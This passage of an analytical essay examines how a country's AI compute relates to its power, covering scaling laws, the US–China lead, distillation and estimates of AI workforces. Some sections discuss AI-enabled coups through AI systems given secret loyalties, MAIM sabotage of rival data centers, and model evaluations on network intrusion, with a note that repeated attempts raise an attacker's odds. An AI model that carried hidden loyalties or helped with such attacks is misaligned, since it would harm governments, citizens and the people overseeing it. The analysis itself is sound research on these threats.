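With the current CINC data, which run to 2022, China might well stay ahead of the United States even when compute is added, though. The American lead in compute share is 0.62, so with seven equal components China stays ahead if its lead in CINC is more than 0.62 ÷ 6, or about 0.103. Its lead in 2007 was 0.057. Since then its share of the world's steel production has grown from a little over a third to more than half, which by itself adds about 0.03 to its lead, and its share of energy consumption has also grown.

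Another odd effect of averaging is that a country can make up for having almost nothing else by buying chips. A small, rich state with 10% of the world's compute and 0.1% of everything else would have a seven-part score of 0.015, higher than Canada's CINC score in 2007. An analyst who thinks compute is useful only in combination with other resources could instead multiply the seven shares together and take the seventh root. This would give the same state 0.0019, slightly less than Finland's 2007 score. But with this method, a great power that stopped making steel would score zero.

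### A ranking that put the Emirates second

A small, rich state with a great many chips is roughly what one widely available ranking made of the UAE. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked countries by total AI computing power, in H100e:

| Rank | Country | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | United States | 39.7 million |
| 2 | UAE | 23.1 million |
| 3 | Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million |
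| 4 | South Korea | 5.1 million |
| 5 | France | 2.4 million |
| 6 | India | 1.2 million |
| 7 | China | 400,000 |

Adding Britain, Finland and Germany brings TRG's 2025 total for the top ten countries to about 79 million. That is about four times the worldwide stock of around 20 million that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026.

Other figures published by TRG Datacenters should have cast doubt on its estimate of the UAE's computing power. It gave the UAE a little over 188,000 AI chips, so each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to reach the total it claimed. An upgraded Blackwell is about as fast as 2.5 H100s. The UAE's data centers supposedly had 6,400 megawatts of power, which works out to 3,600 H100e per megawatt. That is about four times as many as OpenAI's site in Abilene gets per megawatt.

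The most likely explanation is that TRG counted planned data centers as if they were already running. It took 746 clusters from an Epoch AI dataset and did not separate working ones from announced ones. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would account for most of the 6,400 megawatts. A campus planned around future, more efficient chips could also have more computing power per megawatt than is plausible today, and nobody can count its chips until its owners buy them. I infer this from the numbers, but I can think of no other explanation that fits both the chip and electricity figures as well.

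TRG's figure for China, by contrast, is too low. TRG gave China 400,000 H100e, a third of India's total, but legal imports and domestic production alone had given China about 1.2 million by the end of 2025. A dataset built from public information will favor countries that publicize their projects over those that disclose little, and including planned projects makes this bias worse. This is a problem for assessing threats because it can make secretive countries appear to have less compute than they do.

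Such an error would carry over into a power index. The UAE has 29% of TRG's total for the top ten. If AI compute were added to CINC as a seventh component, that share would add 0.042 to the UAE's score, about four times Canada's whole score in 2007.

The UAE's rank also varies between the other indices. It was fifth in Stanford's ranking for 2023, helped by investment, an inflow of AI talent and fast internet. It was nineteenth in the Belfer index, which also relies mainly on data from 2023 but covers four technologies besides AI. Rosenbach and colleagues mention that the Emirati company G42 controls a lot of computing power that the usual measures miss.

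Investment figures are no more reliable than announced megawatts as a measure of a country's compute. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, and finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. CNAS warns that these totals mix money already spent with contracts, budgets and statements of intent. One UAE project, a $3.54 billion government cloud in Abu Dhabi that CNAS lists as operating, has just over 4,000 Blackwell chips, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

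### Gross and net compute

Even a correct count of a country's chips is a gross figure in Beckley's sense. A net figure would leave out chips used for things the country can't easily do without.

Most AI compute is used outside the labs that build the most capable models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab used roughly another 15%. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommender systems. By outside estimates, Meta used about half of its compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and advertisements to show. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which may add 5% to the labs' share. The rest probably goes to smaller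 developers, open-weight models, image and video generation, biology, robotics and other uses.

The labs' share isn't a net figure either, since much of it answers customers' questions. Beckley's three kinds of cost carry over fairly well:

- Production costs include the compute that earns the money to pay for chips. A state that took over all of OpenAI's compute would also end the sales that were going to buy next year's.
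- Welfare costs are the services that people and businesses have come to depend on. These will grow as hospitals, banks and software companies hand more work to AI.
- Security costs include defending the country's own networks, which a state would need to do most in exactly the sort of crisis where it wanted spare compute.

A net measure should also leave out chips that aren't running yet and chips that someone else could switch off. The second group matters most for China. King estimates that Chinese companies rent at least 670,000 H100e abroad, and they could lose access to all of it in a confrontation with the United States. American companies have the same problem on a smaller scale with their data centers abroad, which host governments could seize.

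The law partly determines how much of the remainder a state could redirect. American presidents have used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies put government orders first, and China's 2010 law on defense mobilization allows the state to requisition civilian property. I don't know of any government that has tried to use such powers on AI compute on a large scale, so I reason mostly from commercial cases below.

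Two cases suggest that compute can be reallocated quickly. By May 2026 SpaceX had agreed to rent Anthropic, a competitor, all of its Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e. Meta moved toward frontier AI in late 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that the share of Meta's compute used by its AI lab rose well above half. The systems that rank posts on Instagram are large transformers, the same broad type of model as a chatbot, so the hardware doesn't have to change much. However, both companies acted voluntarily, and SpaceX did so in exchange for a large payment.

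The state's purpose for the compute would also matter. If the government had a good enough model, chips scattered over hundreds of sites could run many copies of it, for instance to search an enemy's software for weaknesses. They would be much less useful for training a new model.

The United States wouldn't need to redirect a large fraction to match China. If 72% of the 16 million H100e that were probably operating at the end of 2025 were in the United States, that is about 11.5 million. China had about 1.9 million at home, including smuggled chips. The United States could equal all of that by redirecting a sixth of its own. So the gross lead of six to one would disappear only if China could put its entire stock to strategic use while the United States managed no more than a sixth. A more centralized state could probably redirect a larger share, but I doubt that the difference would be that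 big. (The advantage would also be smaller for a short crisis in which neither side had time to move much.)

For most other countries, the largest deduction would be for dependence on foreign companies. More than three-fifths of the projects CNAS tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. If a chipmaker stops selling, a government that owns and runs its own hardware won't feel the effects for years, because the chips it already has keep working. Abu Dhabi could feel the effects of its dependence immediately, because Oracle operates its government's "sovereign" cloud.

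## How well compute predicts what AI models can do

The compute a state can direct adds to its power through AI only if it produces capable models, which it generally does. The relationship between training compute and a model's prediction errors is one of the most regular in AI research, but some developers with little compute have built models surprisingly close in capability to those of developers with far more.

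### Scaling laws

A language model's predictions are guesses at the next token of a text. A scaling law gives the loss, or average error in those guesses, that a developer can expect from a given amount of training compute:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

Researchers model a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, as floor + a/C^b, where C is training compute in FLOP. They fit a and b to the results of small training runs. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If b were 0.15, ten times as much compute would remove about 29% of the loss above the floor, and another tenfold increase would remove 29% of the rest. Each equal reduction in loss therefore costs more than the last, but a company can estimate how good a large model's predictions will be before paying to train it.

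For language models, training compute (C), measured in FLOP, is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average probability given to the correct next token was about 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and 47% for the recent model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody could be sure beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, equivalent to a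 probability of about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

### From lower loss to useful abilities

Small changes in loss can matter a lot because useful tasks often have many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 3% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish 19% of the time, and at 99% per step it will finish 72% of the time. Someone who tested only whole tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly, even though the model had improved gradually at each step.

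Loss is also an average over all kinds of text. Very little of it explains how to break into a browser, so a model could become much better at doing this while its overall loss hardly changes.

The figure also leaves out most of what developers do after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers use this to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pachocki notes that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

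Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 is still clearly more capable in use. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other work after the main training run. The small difference in the figures may be partly an artifact, because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which could make the newer models look worse than they are.

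### How much of the difference compute explains

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates why 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored differently on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. It divides the differences in score among four causes: training compute, methods the whole field had learned by the time the model was released, the developer's own methods and data (its "secret sauce"), and a remainder specific to each model.

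Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a 10% chance of answering correctly to 20%, a 50% chance to 69%, or a 90% chance to 95%.

Compute explained about a third of the differences in score among all 809 models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. But at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. That higher figure comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute, which far outweighs any difference in methods.

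The frontier figure is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. They also applied the average effect of compute across all models, but among large models from major developers, ten times the compute multiplied the odds by only 1.6. On their numbers, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement over Llama 2 70B, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute would suggest. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, and the lower multiplier is right, compute accounts for about half of the improvement. It would still be the largest single factor, and it was also the largest when they repeated the analysis without the outside estimates.

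Methods that spread across the field made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period, but the differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much, which is surprisingly low given its reputation for efficiency.

Better algorithms may do less to make up for a country's shortage of chips than one well-known estimate suggests. That estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the individual improvements on small models and, even after adding others from the literature, could account for less than a 100-fold gain.

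Gundlach and colleagues propose that the biggest improvements help more at larger scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023 models, they found that two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale).

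If that is right, many gains credited to algorithms were available mainly to developers who already had a lot of compute. But this is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and Llama 2 70B has about 2,400 times as many.

Epoch AI adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data, and that changing some assumptions could shift estimates by almost a factor of ten. Reinforcement learning is even harder to account for. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they included ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on scale. It is therefore unclear how much of the progress since early 2025, the period in which reasoning models became dominant, is due to compute.

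### A 16-fold advantage and a six-month lead

The competition between the United States and China is a hard test of whether compute predicts what AI models can do. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much training compute as China. According to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), the institute calculated that this should put American models about 13 months ahead, but it observed a lead of about 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation.

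In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model to produce outputs that serve as training data for another. A follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. It gets some of the benefit of the leader's training for the price of the answers. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic found more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

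The 13 months depend on how fast the frontier moves. If two countries have equally good methods, then:

lead in months = 12 × log(compute advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. For a 16-fold compute advantage to equal a 13-month lead, effective compute has to grow about 13-fold a year. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so the efficiency of the methods would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year. The table shows how long the lead would be at other rates of efficiency growth, and for a fivefold advantage, which is roughly the American advantage in total AI compute according to figures in the same Live Trading News article.

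| Yearly improvement in methods | Lead from 16 times the compute | Lead from 5 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 months | 12 months |
| 2.6 times | 13 months | 7.5 months |
| 16 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 60 times | 6 months | 3 months |

The two highest rates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given score has been falling. At those rates, the 16-fold advantage would be worth six to eight months, about what the institute observed, leaving no discrepancy for distillation to explain. This doesn't rule out distillation, which is probably one reason some of the models in MIRI's data took so little compute to train.

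The 16-fold figure is uncertain. If it is right, it is more relevant than the fivefold one, because chips used to rank videos don't train frontier models. But outsiders can easily miss compute used for training. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reports that the White House said Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, using data taken from American labs. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

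Even if American models should be 13 months ahead, subtracting the observed lead from that figure gives the value of everything China gains by following, of which distillation is only one part. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely, but calls the effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese labs also learn which methods are worth trying, buy the same specialized training tasks more cheaply, read researchers' posts and perhaps steal secrets, and stopping distillation would not prevent any of this.

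Two changes in autumn 2026 may provide a better test. The United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American labs strengthened their defenses against distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between Chinese and American models, previously three to six months, could widen to about nine. That would be good evidence that Chinese labs had relied on American chips or model outputs, but it would be hard to tell which, because access to both shrank at about the same time.

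### What counts as six months behind

The observed lead also depends on who measures it and how. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Subtracting that range from the institute's 13 months would put China's gain from following closely anywhere between nine months and minus one month. US government evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

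*China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a much smaller gap. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The percentage means little, because Arena's ratings, like those in chess, have no natural zero. The gap was 39 points, so people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The models are close by this measure, but many people can't tell which of two answers to a difficult question is right.

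Tests that developers can see in advance also seem to understate how far other models trail the leading ones. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how uneven a follower's abilities can be. Moonshot said that it was comparable to the best American models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, and the UK's AI Security Institute then tested it on cyberattacks:

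| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall score on exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks until then. These preliminary results come from a few tests and don't cover K3's other abilities. CFR estimates that K3 is closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This is plausible because safeguards make the public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying them would have fewer good answers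 to train on.

### Ability without training compute

Followers can reach a given level of ability with less and less compute as more efficient methods spread. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. At the lower of MIRI's two rates, matching a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later and 2 × 10^24 the year after that. But the frontier will have moved by then, and Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

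Some of the apparent drop in the compute needed to reach a given capability comes from not counting the compute used to train earlier models. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers. The lower figure comes from Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original. That figure excludes the compute used to train the original.

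Open weights let people skip training. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK institute measured a gap of four to seven months for cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Running these models still takes substantial hardware. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed. About a dozen H200 chips could hold them in memory.

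More compute at inference can also make up for less in training, by letting a model reason for longer or try repeatedly. On ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, Kimi K3.1 Pro answers 29.8% correctly on a single try, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With five tries per question, Kimi gets at least one right answer on 39.0% of the questions, which closes about two-thirds of the gap if someone can tell which answer is right.

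An attacker with many chips and a mediocre model may be as dangerous as one with a few chips and an excellent model, because success in an attack is often obvious and the attacker can keep trying until it happens. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while two of the leading closed models did so six and seven times. If K3's real success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A model with a 60% rate would need only three. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of K3's real rate, and the simulation had no defenders, who might notice repeated failures.

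Inference therefore weakens the case for judging a state by the training compute of its models and strengthens the case for counting its chips, because a state that downloads a model trained elsewhere still needs the hardware to run a million copies of it.

### Models the public hasn't seen

These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading American labs have better unreleased ones. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 was noticeably better than Anthropic's best released model, but the gain was smaller than that model's improvement over its predecessor.

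By November the difference had apparently grown. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says Axios reported that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones. Many employees doubted that the strongest could be released safely. Anonymous insiders can exaggerate, but some of the evidence is public. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

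The gap between each country's best models may therefore be wider than the gap between their best public ones. If an American lab keeps a model to itself for three months and a Chinese lab releases its own at once, a public lead of 6.5 months means an actual lead of 9.5. Chinese labs may hold models back too, which would reduce the actual lead. Secrecy also gives followers less to copy. ChinaTalk reasons that if American labs held each model for six months longer, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the actual gap might stay the same or grow.

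One advantage of counting chips over testing models is that the count includes the chips Anthropic used to train Model 2, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

### The frontier, a single model and a follower

Compute is most useful for predicting how far the frontier as a whole will advance over several years. No developer's advantage in methods is nearly as large as the growth in compute over that time, and lucky and unlucky training runs partly cancel out. For the same reason, a shortage of chips shows up more clearly across a country's AI industry than in its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than individual training runs. A company can usually find enough chips for one important model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers.

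Compute is a poor guide to what a single model can do. Mertens and colleagues found that even after allowing for developer, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. By their figures, one company could train two models with the same compute in the same year, expect both to score 50%, and find that one scores 35% and the other 65%. A model can also change a lot without a new main training run. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by adding large-scale reinforcement learning to K3, and users had markedly more success with it on long tasks.

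Among companies that trail the leading AI developers, one with more compute can be further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of the leading open-weight models on December 3, 2026 by finding when a public closed model had first matched their scores. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies combined.

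## From capable models to strategic and misuse threats

A strategic threat would take many copies of a capable model, so total compute is a fair guide to it. Total compute is a very poor guide to misuse, because misuse might take only one copy.

### How many AI workers a stock of chips could run

The most direct way to turn compute into power is to run many copies of a capable model as workers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI agents turn capital into labor, so a country's power will depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

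Any estimate of the number of workers needs a long series of assumptions. Epoch AI arrived at its figure of 7 million for OpenAI in late 2025 like this:

- In practice, 480,000 H100e can do about 10^25 FLOP a day, because chips running a model reach only 5% to 30% of their peak speed.
- GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, which allows somewhere between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic suggested about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.
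- A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. If GPT-5's tokens were worth as much as a person's, the chips could do the work of 80 million people.
- On software tasks that take a person an hour, however, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate the chips could do the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Combining the last two results gave the estimate of 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100e. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a guess at that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

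The table below applies Epoch AI's ratio, and the ends of its 90% interval, to other stocks of chips. It assumes that the chips only run a model like GPT-5. A "worker" means the output of one person working an eight-hour day.

| Chips | H100e | Workers | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 2,400 smuggled H100s ordered for a Chinese appliance maker | 2,400 | 35,000 | 2,000 to 1.5 million |
| Half of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 870,000 | 13 million | 700,000 to 540 million |
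| China's chips at home, including smuggled ones | 1.9 million | 28 million | 1.6 million to 1.2 billion |
| Operating chips in the United States | 11.5 million | 170 million | 10 million to 7 billion |

(The second row uses half because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.)

With ranges this wide, the totals mean little. Comparisons between countries are more reliable, because a mistake about how many tokens make up a day's work affects both sides equally. If both ran equally good models, the United States would have six times as many workers as China at either end of the range, because that is the ratio of their chips. Converting chips to workers therefore adds nothing to the comparison.

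The conversion is more useful for showing how small a stock of chips could still matter. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier labs employ around 10,000 people in total. By the central estimate, 700 H100e could do as much work as that many people, but only on tasks the model can do. Adding copies doesn't help with the rest, and in 2025 GPT-5 couldn't do most people's whole jobs.

Forecasters made such estimates well before GPT-5 existed. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about 3 million copies of GPT-5 to run in parallel and ten times as many of GPT-6. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI could do everything people can, and expected them to run at more than ten times human speed soon afterwards.

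### Faster research, cyberattacks and weapons

A country or company could use its AI workers to improve AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a model that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. At 15 workers per H100e, running those copies around the clock would take about 200,000 H100e, or 12% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A single lab could therefore attempt it without a national program.

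Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon* argues that AIs doing research would need the same chips as their experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck and the AI's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the lab should run no copies of the AI at all. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human speed, and 35% for experiments.

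The objection is a good reason to doubt that a million AI researchers would achieve as much as a million extra human researchers with their own laboratories, but it doesn't make compute less important. If progress is limited by experiments, the side with more chips can run more experiments and should pull further ahead. If it is limited by ideas, 200,000 H100e might be enough to win, and China has several times that many.

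The military route is harder to assess. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage. A state might get weapons that let it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly disable a country's infrastructure. Or it might undermine deterrence, for example by locating every nuclear submarine or building an effective missile defense.

Cyberattacks need little besides software and access to a target, so spare compute might give a state an advantage within weeks. Finding submarines requires sensors across whole oceans, and missile defense requires interceptors. States must build and deploy both after AI has designed them. A state's chip count therefore probably predicts its future strength in cyberwar better than its future strength at sea.

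### Data centers as warning signs and targets

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to watch each other's largest data centers and, if necessary, attack them. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that built it could dominate everyone else if it kept control and would endanger them if it lost control, so its rivals would try to disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would dare to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

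The attacks they foresee escalate from spying to hidden sabotage of a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling. Next come missile strikes, which they consider probably unnecessary, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

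The case for focusing on chips rests partly on a reported correlation of over 95% between compute and performance on standard tests, which would mean that compute accounts for at least 90% of the variation. Mertens and colleagues, however, found that compute explained about a third of the differences among 809 recent models. The relationship will be much stronger in comparisons that include tiny early models than in comparisons among large modern ones, which are the models a state would compare when deciding whether to sabotage a rival.

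A bigger difficulty is that a rival can see a data center without knowing what runs inside it. In a MAIM standoff, a state can expect an attack if any rival believes the state's project is too risky, so a false alarm could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem and propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it was building a destabilizing model. They also want data centers kept away from cities.

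Sabotage also works best against a project that needs a single site. A final training run may need one, but copies of a finished model can run at many sites. The largest data center had only 3% to 4% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so a country that lost it could move an AI research effort elsewhere.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic to deterrence than to an arms race, because mutual threats slow both sides down. But it finds it implausible that threats could stop AI progress permanently, and it warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile strikes could deter them. Better security at AI labs helps prevent model theft, but it could therefore also make this standoff more dangerous.

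### Seizing power from inside

National shares of compute also don't measure the risk that a few people could turn a country's AI against its own government or citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this risk in *AI-enabled coups*, written for the research organization Forethought. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to plot a coup, and that even established democracies are at risk.

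Coups have always needed cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. AI systems that could replace them would remove that check. If one H100e can do the work of 15 people, doing the desk work of a million officials would take about 67,000 H100e, less than Huawei's Horinger site has. Replacing soldiers would also take robots or drones.

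Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways advanced AI would make a coup easier. Developers could make an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a handful of people could keep exclusive access to the most powerful AI abilities, such as planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

The usual concentration indices are of limited help here. Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within them, and the HHI measures only the first. If five labs had equal compute, the HHI would be 0.20, the minimum for five labs, whether each lab gave its best model to thousands of staff and outside inspectors or only to its chief executive and two associates. To assess concentration within projects, one would need information that chip counts don't contain: who can give a model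 instructions, who can see those instructions, and who can stop them.

### Does it matter who is first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who began studying earlier technological revolutions for lessons about AI, disputes the importance of being first. The usual account, which he calls the leading-sector theory, is that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that the two industrial revolutions and the later contest between the United States and Japan in information technology did not fit this theory. According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (2025), his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on diffusion, the spread of a technology throughout a country's economy.

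By the late 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and the United States went on to use computers across far more of its economy than Japan did.

If Ding is right, analysts should pay less attention to who trains the best model and more to how many firms, hospitals and government offices use a good one. For Ding, lasting power comes from the chips that serve ordinary businesses, even though analysts might subtract those chips when estimating how much compute a state could redirect in a crisis. A lead of six or seven months in model quality would also seem unimportant, since adoption takes years.

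Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that judging a country by its innovation is misleading when it is much better or worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He had already made this case about China in an article on its "diffusion deficit", and The Wire China reports his view that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. On his account, the American lead is greater than it looks from comparing the two countries' best models.

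Ding told the senators that his argument mainly concerns long-term economic growth and applies less to other ways AI could affect national security. This limit is important because a cyberweapon doesn't need to spread through the economy before a government can use it. Hendrycks and colleagues also call successful adoption a determining factor in national strength.

The underlying disagreement is about how fast AI will improve. If it improves gradually, as electricity and computers did, rivals will have time to copy each breakthrough and diffusion will matter most. If AI speeds up AI research tenfold, a country could gain a decisive lead before its rivals have finished adopting the previous generation. Three historical cases can't settle this, because none of them involved a technology that did its own research.

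### A cryptographic attack for $100,000

People who misuse a model usually pay only to use it, because someone else has already paid for the training, which is the expensive part. A case from July 2026 gives an idea of how little that use can cost.

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way for computers to check that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency NIST was still considering it after two years and two rounds of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK that makes its keys easier to recover. The expected number of steps needed to attack the smallest version fell from 2^64 to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical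 to attack. The designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme a day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

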